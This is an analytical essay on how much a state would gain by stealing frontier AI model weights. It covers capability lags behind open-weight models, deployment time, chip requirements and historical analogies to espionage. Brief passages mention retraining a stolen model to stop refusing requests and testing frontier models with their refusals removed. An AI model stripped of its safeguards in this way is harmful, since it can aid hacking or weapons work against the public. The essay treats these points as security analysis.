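*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as a target of its own. The RAND study extends the 2024 work on protecting weights to "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to design and train a model, improve it after its main training, and run it efficiently. The study notes that access to the weights can reveal some of these insights, such as parts of the architecture. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the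 weights.

Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, but a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The study cites estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This pace makes insights valuable but also means some soon become outdated.

Spies would often have to steal weights and insights in different ways. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight may fit into a few sentences and exist in code, notes, messages and researchers' heads. The experts RAND consulted were most worried about human intelligence, including employees who give something away in casual conversation. The recording device that an OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding in a conference room could have picked up an insight, but not the weights.

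Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, which rely heavily on dividing secrets among separate teams. At the highest levels, companies would have to restrict travel and remote work, and possibly house researchers on site. The twenty experts at the study's workshop largely agreed on basic precautions, but disagreed about whether the stricter ones justified the harm to research.

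An insight is useful only to a thief with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it. China's leading AI companies have all three, so a training method might help them more than a single finished model. A state that cannot train large models would usually get more from the weights, although it could sell a stolen insight to a country that can.

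## How long a stolen model would stay ahead of domestic ones

Running a stolen model gives a state an advantage only until it can download one that does the same work, though clues about a rival's training methods may stay useful for years. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about two to eight months on most measures of general ability. A state loses part of that lead while deploying the stolen model, and needs enough chips to benefit from the rest.

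### The lag in general ability

For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a closed model on sale first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores came from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

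Measured by the same method, earlier releases were 71 days behind (Meta's Llama 3.1), 130 days (DeepSeek's R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. These figures count only closed models on public sale, and Raschka noted that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Russia, Iran and North Korea can also use Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download. A stolen model would therefore give Russia about the same lead in ability as it would give China, although Woodward and Rogoyski point out that firms in only two countries make the most capable models.

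### Why the estimates differ

The same model can look two months behind on one measure and eight months behind on another.

| Model | Shortest estimate of its lag | Longest estimate of its lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 8 months, on CAISI's tests |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months, on Artificial Analysis's main index | About 6 months, on CAISI's tests |
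| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months, on Artificial Analysis's main index | 4.4 to 5.3 months, on Epoch AI's index |

The GLM-5.2 figure in the middle column comes from yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and both Kimi K3 figures come from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found that overall it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In mathematics it came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scoring 96 per cent to GPT-5.5's 99 per cent on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

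CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar difference between developers' tests and its own. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's tests the model did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

Published tests can overstate a model's ability because their questions end up in training data and developers train models on similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The longer estimate is probably a better guide to secret work, because an intelligence agency's own files are more like a private test in that no model has been trained on them.

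Easy tests can also hide a gap, as the easiest drone task did. CAISI's statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the probability of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI converts its estimates of models' abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. By this estimate, GPT-5.5 would solve 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. On a test where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 96 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 could score at most four percentage points higher.

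The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. scaling01 objected that Artificial Analysis's main index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent work and short coding problems and does not account for how hard each test is. Epoch AI's index, which does estimate difficulty, usually shows a longer lag. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on that index since January.

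Tests can also understate a model's abilities. CAISI gives every model the same standard agent software and a limited number of tokens, whereas a state would build software around one model and let it work for longer. Prompt wording also affects results, and GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt recommended by Z.ai. But closed models also do better with more effort, so nobody knows whether such preparation would narrow or widen the gap.

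CAISI is unlikely to have reached its longer estimates by deliberately choosing benchmarks that favored American models, although it belongs to a government that would like those models to be ahead. It chose the benchmarks for its DeepSeek evaluation before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of them to check that it was running the model properly.

An average can also hide the gap on the task a state cares about. scaling01 noted that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3 covered hacking, biology or chemistry. According to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot then removed hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A state that wants a hacking model may therefore have to wait longer than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for hacking.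 Kimi K3 was also far behind on Anthropic's harder drone tests.

### How many useful months a thief would get

A thief needs time to get a stolen model running. AI companies don't publish the software that runs their closed models, so the thief's engineers may have to write their own and adapt it to the chips they have. They would probably also train the model to stop refusing requests, connect it to the agency's tools and check it for backdoors. If all this takes two months, the thief gets one month of advantage when domestic models are three months behind the stolen one, and five months when they are seven months behind.

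Commey separates the moment when someone obtains a model from the moment when they can use it effectively, and this applies to published models too. If L is the lag, d the time needed to deploy the stolen model and f the time needed to deploy the free model that matches it, then the useful time is

U = L − d + f.

If the agency needs a month to install the free model, a three-month lag gives the thief two useful months instead of one. If the stolen model takes four months to deploy and the free one takes none, U is negative, and the thief would have done better to wait for the free model.

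Claude Fable 5.1 shows how small the gain can be. A thief who stole it on the day Anthropic released it and took two months to deploy it would have had only a few days of general advantage before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. With the same deployment time, a theft one month later would have given no general advantage. Domestic developers are catching up from the day a model is released, so each week it takes to steal the model shortens the lead.

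Stealing a model before its release gives the thief a longer lead over domestic ones. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A thief who took it on the first day would have gained those six weeks on top of the model's lead after the announcement. Most states could not rent the restricted model in the meantime.

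It's hard to tell in advance how long a stolen model's lead will last. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Raschka and CAISI report the backward-looking gap because they can measure it, but a thief would need to forecast the forward-looking one.

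In July scaling01 extended the trend lines on Epoch AI's index to estimate when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. The general Chinese trend reached that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, and Moonshot's own trend reached it in late December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. By November it had overtaken Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used, and Fable 5's score on Epoch AI's index was almost the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. That would make the gap about seven months, though the two indexes measure different things and Moonshot had held back some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

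Based on these dates, a thief who took Mythos Preview on 24 February and needed two months to deploy it would have had a general advantage for a little over six months. A thief who took it on the day of the announcement would have had about five months.

A state with several ways to get a good model has less reason to steal one. Commey adds the rates at which each route produces a substitute. Suppose a state would wait an average of one year for its own companies to match a stolen model and six months for a foreign company to publish an equal one. The rates are one and two per year, which add up to three, so the average wait for whichever comes first is four months. This assumes that the routes are independent and that each has a constant chance of success over time. Chinese companies learn from one another's models, so they are not fully independent, and the real wait would probably be somewhat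 longer.

The lag may now be growing. Parekh (2026) argued in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Chinese companies had stayed close to the Americans by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and the answers of American models. Washington and the American AI companies moved to restrict all three in November. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. If a stolen model took two months to deploy, a nine-month lag would keep it ahead of domestic models for seven months after that. But the same restrictions would make it harder for China to find the chips to run it.

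### The chips needed for one copy

To run a model at full speed, a state has to fit the model's weights into the fast memory attached to its chips. A model with three trillion weights takes up three terabytes at one byte per weight. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of this memory, so one copy needs 24 chips. Two bytes per weight would about double that number, but one byte is usually enough. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a one-byte form and found no significant loss of performance.

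Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so it needs 22 of the same chips, almost as many as the hypothetical stolen model. scaling01 repeated a rumour that Mythos, whose size is secret, has 10 trillion weights, which would take 79 chips.

One copy can serve many users at once, but each session needs its own memory to keep track of what the model has read and written. Suppose a long agent session needs five gigabytes. With 24 chips, the weights leave 72 gigabytes free, enough for 14 sessions. With 32 chips, they leave more than 1,000 gigabytes free, enough for about 200. The chips would probably become too slow before memory ran out, so a more cautious guess is that 32 chips could run 50 sessions at a reasonable speed.

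Thirty-two chips are not very expensive for a state. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about $79,000 per H100, including the buildings and power supply. Thirty-two Ascend 910Cs have roughly the power of 24 H100s, so they would cost about $2 million at the same rate, though smugglers would charge more.

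Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claimed to have trained a model with one trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Eight chips with 128 gigabytes of memory each could hold that model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined whether Meituan's claim was technically plausible.

### Which uses need many chips

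The table assumes 50 sessions for every 32 chips. The figure for intercepts uses Mythos Preview's speed in the account-linking test, at which one session would take about 4,950 hours per billion words.

| Use | Sessions at once | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons design team with ten agents | 10 | 32 |
| Twenty hackers with five agents each | 100 | 64 |
| Reading ten billion words of intercepts a day | About 2,060 | About 1,300 |
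| An agent for each of a million officials | 1,000,000 | 640,000 |

Most of the work that a stolen model would do much better than a free one needs few chips, because a small number of experts can direct the agents that build exploits or write missile software. Reading text in bulk takes more chips, but a free model can do most of that work. A government that wanted to use the stolen model for everyday office work would need hundreds of thousands of chips, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could probably do that work almost as well.

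China's chips would easily cover everything in the table except the last row. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the rooftop cooling units at the Inner Mongolian data centre in satellite images to estimate how much power its buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips. Because the method involves several guesses, these could be equivalent to anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. On the central estimate, reading ten billion words a day would take a little over 1 per cent of the 910Cs, but running an agent for each of a million officials would take six such data centres.

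Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This gap matters most for work that improves steadily with more computing, such as running thousands of agents on AI research. If China stole the best American research model, an American company could still run many more copies of it.

Huawei's chips can already serve large numbers of users. Chinese-made chips have started to run popular models, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. In December, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published the software it uses for this, which could help engineers adapt a stolen model to the same chips, though they would still have to write the parts specific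 to that model.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which large models need in great quantity, may hold Huawei back more than the design of its chips. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories make more, but expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from almost three times to nine times.

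Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger this year. A spy agency could not safely put stolen weights on those machines, because the owner might notice them or give them to the United States. But Chinese companies could move ordinary work abroad and free more domestic chips for the stolen model.

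Russia, Iran and North Korea are less able to make such exchanges. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China and the United States control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and all other countries share the rest. All three states could probably find 32 suitable chips for a hacking team. Finding 1,300 for reading intercepts would be much harder for North Korea than for Russia. A state that could not find that many could use a small free model to read intercepts instead.

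## How analysts have judged the military value of a theft

Published opinions on what a stolen model would be worth to an army or spy service range from a few months' convenience to a decisive advantage in a future war. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the models a state already has. Analysts expect a theft to add a great deal if they picture a state with no good model of its own, and much less if they picture one already running Kimi K3.1 Pro.

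### The case for a large gain

In its 2024 study, RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because of what they cost to produce, which can be very different from what a thief gains. RAND recognised this difference, writing that how well a company should protect a model depends partly on whether people can already get comparable capabilities elsewhere. It did not try to settle that question.

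Sella Nevo, the study's first author, was more specific in an interview published on 1 August 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Rodriguez asked whether newer models would soon make a stolen one worthless. Nevo answered that newer models do matter in a long competition between countries, but that even there a theft "might give an attacker years of advantage" over where the attacker would otherwise have been. Nevo was more worried about someone using the model to do something terrible. The stolen model would be just as useful for that if the developer had a better one a few months later.

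"Years" was probably too long even then, because Meta had published Llama 3.1 about a week earlier, and by Raschka's measure it was 71 days behind the best closed model. The point about terrible acts is stronger, but it holds only as long as no free model can help with the same act.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief opinion column written before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, is about models that companies have built but not released. The columnist expected China to use a stolen model to find software flaws, produce training data for Chinese companies and automate some of their research. Chinese engineers could also distil it into smaller models that need fewer chips, which would partly defeat American export controls.

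The Chinese military already used American open-weight models, so the columnist thought it would use stolen ones too. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't show how much the military would gain. The column also cites a model that used over 246 separate actions to break into a simulated copy of a company's network, and a reasoning test on which OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent and the older GPT-4o scored 5 per cent. The first example has no comparison and the second compares two American models, so neither shows how much better a stolen model would be than a Chinese one. The columnist put Chinese models 7 to 10 months behind American ones, so if deployment takes two months, a stolen current model would be five to eight months ahead of Chinese models when the military began using it.

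In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model in February 2027, and China uses the copy mostly to speed up its own AI research. The military gain comes later, from the better models that this research produces. China has far fewer chips than the United States in the scenario, as in reality, so it can run fewer copies of the model as researchers. In November 2026 the project moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If this is right, a model worth stealing for this purpose could exist within about a year.

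Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would be "utterly decisive" in military competition, and that AI companies should therefore expect the full force of foreign espionage. His claim is about a future model and assumes that the other side has nothing comparable. A 2025 article in *War on the Rocks* argues for acting before such a model exists, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve within months.

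Anthropic has written more about China's military than any other AI company. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) predicts that a government controlling a model with a new ability, such as coordinating drone swarms, could field that ability in "weeks, not years". It also describes a scenario in which a Chinese company reaches the level of Mythos Preview before an American one. Beijing would then have been the first to have a model that finds and combines software flaws by itself, and could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure.

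A theft would give Beijing less than that, because the defenders would have the model too. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. "Weeks" may be realistic for a hacking team that already has the chips and software to run the model, but it looks optimistic for a large organisation, given that the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude.

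### Free models, copied answers and chips

Woodward and Rogoyski wrote about countries that might lose access to American models, but judging the value of a theft raises much the same question of how good a model a state can run for itself. They concluded that open-weight models are a more capable insurance policy than people commonly assume. Banerjee's doubt that any government would pay $100 million for stolen weights also rests on comparing them with the models a state can run for itself.

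The comparison depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Woodward and Rogoyski warned that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models, for example after someone used one against Chinese interests, and in May Anthropic thought Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models to themselves. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so this had not generally happened by December. If it did, China could still use the unpublished models, but Russia, Iran and North Korea might not be able to, and a theft would then be worth more to them than to China.

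Elbaum argued that adversaries don't need to break into anything, because they can distil public American models. By Elbaum's figures, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15 per cent. Elbaum reasoned that Chinese companies had too little computing power for all the trial and error needed to discover frontier abilities themselves, so distillation probably explains much of their progress. Elbaum acknowledged that the share is hard to quantify. This argument by elimination is weaker if Chinese companies have more smuggled or rented chips than estimated.

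Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* likewise warns that abilities copied from American models can reach the Chinese military through Beijing's policy of sharing civilian technology with the armed forces. It predicts that the gain will vary with the ability copied and the skill of the company copying it.

Elbaum's remedy implies that some thefts would still be valuable. The Pentagon would get several months of exclusive access to each important new model, and the government would pay the developer for delaying its public release. If that access is worth paying for, it would also be valuable to a rival military. A spy who stole the model on the first day could give the rival nearly the same head start, when outsiders could not yet distil the model because it had not been released to the public.

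In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China built itself, trained in secret and gave only to the People's Liberation Army, for drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. His first priority was to keep advanced chips out of China. He also wanted to stop large-scale distillation and test all sufficiently capable models, but he did not list protecting weights among the remedies. He thought distillation could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

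Chip controls could also make theft more attractive to Beijing by holding back Chinese models. A stolen model is already trained, and training is the step that needs the most chips.

### What Chinese analysts have written

No Chinese official or researcher is known to have published an estimate of what a stolen American model would be worth. Publishing one would come close to admitting an interest in getting such a model.

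Some Chinese comments bear on the question indirectly. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The analyst was reacting to the announcement, not reporting a test, and Anthropic chose the quotation for its policy paper. The same paper reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies blame export controls for the chip shortage that holds them back. The executives want to buy American chips and Anthropic wants to prevent the sale, so both have an interest in describing the controls as effective. Chinese officials and state media mostly call the controls futile, and they have an interest in seeing them lifted.

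The Next Web reported that Beijing was preparing measures, including sanctions and a blacklist for American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. These preparations show how much Chinese officials distrust Anthropic, but not whether they want its model weights.

### Stolen fighter designs and stolen weights

Scholars of international relations long assumed that rising powers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because the leading country pays for research and the others copy the results. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argued that weapons have become too complex for this to work. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters. The paper attributes the difference to an exponential increase in complexity, which has hindered imitation more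 than globalisation and better communications have helped it.

The two scholars explained their reasoning to Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*. Stolen designs may be out of date, and they often leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together. Much of the missing knowledge exists only in the experience of large numbers of engineers and skilled workers. Even a tiny mistake, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or the wrong water used to rinse a weld, can bring down an aircraft. Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. China was meant to be an easy case for the opposite view, because it had the help of foreign investment, foreign trade and extensive espionage.

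Political scientists objected that a determined government will overcome the obstacles, while engineers and procurement officials largely agreed with the Gillis. On fighters, the engineers' opinion probably deserves more weight, because they know what the designs leave out.

A thief who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to build the engine, but a model's weights are the finished product. A copied file is identical to the original, so it has no equivalent of the impure turbine blade, and the weights already reflect the skills of the people who trained the model. Andrea Gilli came close to describing this exception when Gady asked about 3D printing. He accepted that writing down every technical detail and using standard machines might make some components easier to reproduce, though not whole engines or radars.

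Encryption software is a closer parallel. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source code, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000.

The Gillis' argument applies again when the thief wants more than the model itself. They point out that a perfect aircraft part can corrode early because of the metal next to it. Similarly, a model that summarises clean text well may do badly on garbled radio transcripts or misread undocumented codes in a radar database. The thief's side has to find and fix these faults, but the theft does not supply people with the experience to do that, or people who could train the next version.

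Mauro Gilli's 2019 forecast about drones is a reason for caution. He told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", because drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and needed communications networks that most countries lacked. He meant the military drones of that time, but small drones built from commercial parts have since become central to the war in Ukraine. They are cheap enough to lose, and their makers can change them every few weeks. Software written with a stolen model is more like those drones than a stealth fighter, so the difficulty of copying fighters is probably a poor guide to it.

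### Which organisations could use it

In *Correspondence* (2019), Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated the Gillis' article in the journal that had published it. Michael Horowitz had already argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that, to gain from a new military technology, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it.

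The aircraft carrier shows why the second requirement matters. Britain invented it in 1918, but battleship officers ran the Royal Navy and used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies treated the carrier as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applied the theory to AI. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, but the result is software, which spreads more easily than a ship. A thief therefore avoids most of the training cost, the theory's first requirement. Horowitz expected AI to spread slowly if training cost too much for most countries, through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. Horowitz also expected trained systems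 to need little computing power to run, which was reasonable for the narrow systems of 2018 but is wrong for a model that needs dozens of chips per copy.

Theft does not help with the second requirement, organizational change. Horowitz thought software that labels drone footage would be easy to adopt because it doesn't change anyone's job or rank. He expected a switch from a few expensive aircraft to swarms of cheap ones to be much harder because it threatens the pilots who run air forces. As an example of this resistance, he cited the military's decision not to fund the X-47B, an American drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself.

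On this theory, a stolen model would help hackers, translators and analysts first, because they already work at computers and a better model would change their tools more than their jobs. It would help least where officers have to let software choose objectives or draw up battle plans. In 2023 and 2024 the People's Liberation Army asked suppliers for software that could do this, among other things. Authoritarian governments may push harder than others to hand such decisions to software because, as Horowitz noted, they distrust their own people and like the idea of relying on them less.

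Horowitz argued in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that AI's many civilian uses will limit the advantage of being first in most areas. That also limits the value of a theft, because the original owner would soon have lost the copied advantage anyway.

China may be particularly weak at adopting new technology. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) found that China, like the Soviet Union in the 1960s, is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. Chinese businesses have been slow to take up industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. If Chinese ministries have the same trouble, a stolen model would give China more new technology, which it already has plenty of. But the evidence concerns businesses across a whole economy, and a hacking unit of 20 people can adopt a new tool even if those businesses are slow to do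 so.

Anthropic feared that Beijing might integrate slightly weaker models into its economy and security services faster than democracies do, and so make up for the difference in quality. Beijing would then have little need to steal a better model.

### How much time spies saved the Soviet atomic programme

The best-known estimate of time saved by espionage concerns the Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb team, worked at Los Alamos in 1944. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway, reported that Fuchs gave the Soviets key information on implosion, one of the methods of detonating a bomb. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of the time. Much later, the Federation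 of American Scientists cited estimates that all the atomic spies together saved the Soviets about two years.

Both figures are informed judgments, which cannot be tested, about how much longer the Soviet bomb would have taken without spies. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so by Dean's estimate it would otherwise have done so between August 1950 and August 1951. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in early 1950, before either date. A year or two can therefore matter a great deal if an important decision falls within it.

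Stealing model weights would save a thief a larger share of the work than Fuchs's spying saved the Soviets. Fuchs supplied knowledge, and the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb, whereas a stolen model works once it is on suitable chips. But no country was about to make a working atomic bomb publicly available, while in 2026 companies published strong AI models every few months, so a stolen model's lead over free ones is likely to be much shorter than two years.

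The Soviet bomb also kept its value after the Americans built better ones, because an old bomb can still destroy a city. Most uses of a stolen model would not keep their value in this way, apart from the terrible acts that worried Nevo. Fuchs's reports were closer to the training methods and design ideas that RAND calls algorithmic insights than to weights, and they taught Soviet scientists something they could use again in later weapons.

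### What the judgments rest on

The table sets out what each analyst compared the stolen model or weapon with, and the kind of evidence behind the conclusion.

| Who | Judgment | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo, in Rodriguez and Harris | Possibly years of advantage; lasting danger from terrible acts | The thief's domestic model | Assertion by an expert |
| The Cipher Brief | Large gain for hacking, the military and AI research | Domestic models 7 to 10 months behind | Assertion, with test scores of American models |
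| *AI 2027* | Faster AI research, then military gain | Domestic model | Assertion, as a scenario |
| Situational Awareness | Decisive, once superintelligence exists | No comparable model | Assertion |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | New abilities in use within weeks | No comparable model | Assertion |
| Amodei of Anthropic, July 2026 | Chips are the most effective thing to control | Domestic model built without American chips | Assertion, based on the trend that more computing gives better models |
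| Elbaum | Distillation makes a break-in unnecessary | Domestic models improved by distillation | Assertion, with figures on computing power |
| Woodward and Rogoyski | Open-weight models are better than people assume | Open-weight model | Measurement of models by government testers |
| Banerjee | Governments have little reason to pay much | Open-weight model | Assertion |
| Gilli and Gilli | Stolen designs no longer save time or money | Domestic weapon | Two historical cases; an analogy for AI |
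| Horowitz | Gain depends on the organisation | No fixed comparison | Historical cases; an analogy for AI |
| Dean, on the Soviet bomb | One to two years saved | Domestic programme without spies | Assertion by an official; an analogy for AI |

Only Woodward and Rogoyski relied on measurements that compare a frontier model with one a state could run without stealing it, and those measurements cover only hacking. No public study has directly measured the military value of a stolen model.

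The tests Anthropic published in September 2026 come closest to measuring the military value of a theft, because they compared its own models with Kimi K3 on the same targeting and drone tasks. But the models worked without human help, and the drone and account-linking tasks were simulated. Only the location tasks used real photographs and posts. Anthropic suggested that AI would mainly benefit small groups that lack expertise and states short of analysts or engineers. It did not settle how far AI can help either of them overcome a shortage of materials.

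A direct study would give teams of trained people the same job, some with a frontier model whose refusals had been removed and the rest with the best free model, and count how many succeeded. Suppose 40 per cent of teams succeed with the free model and 60 per cent with the frontier model. The researchers would need about 95 teams for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold. Few organisations could spare 190 teams of exploit writers or missile engineers. The study would need fewer teams if each did several tasks with both models.

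An AI company could supply the models, and an agency such as the NSA could supply the people. Either may already have run a smaller trial in secret. They would have good reason not to publish it, because any foreign intelligence service could use the result to decide how hard to try to steal a model.
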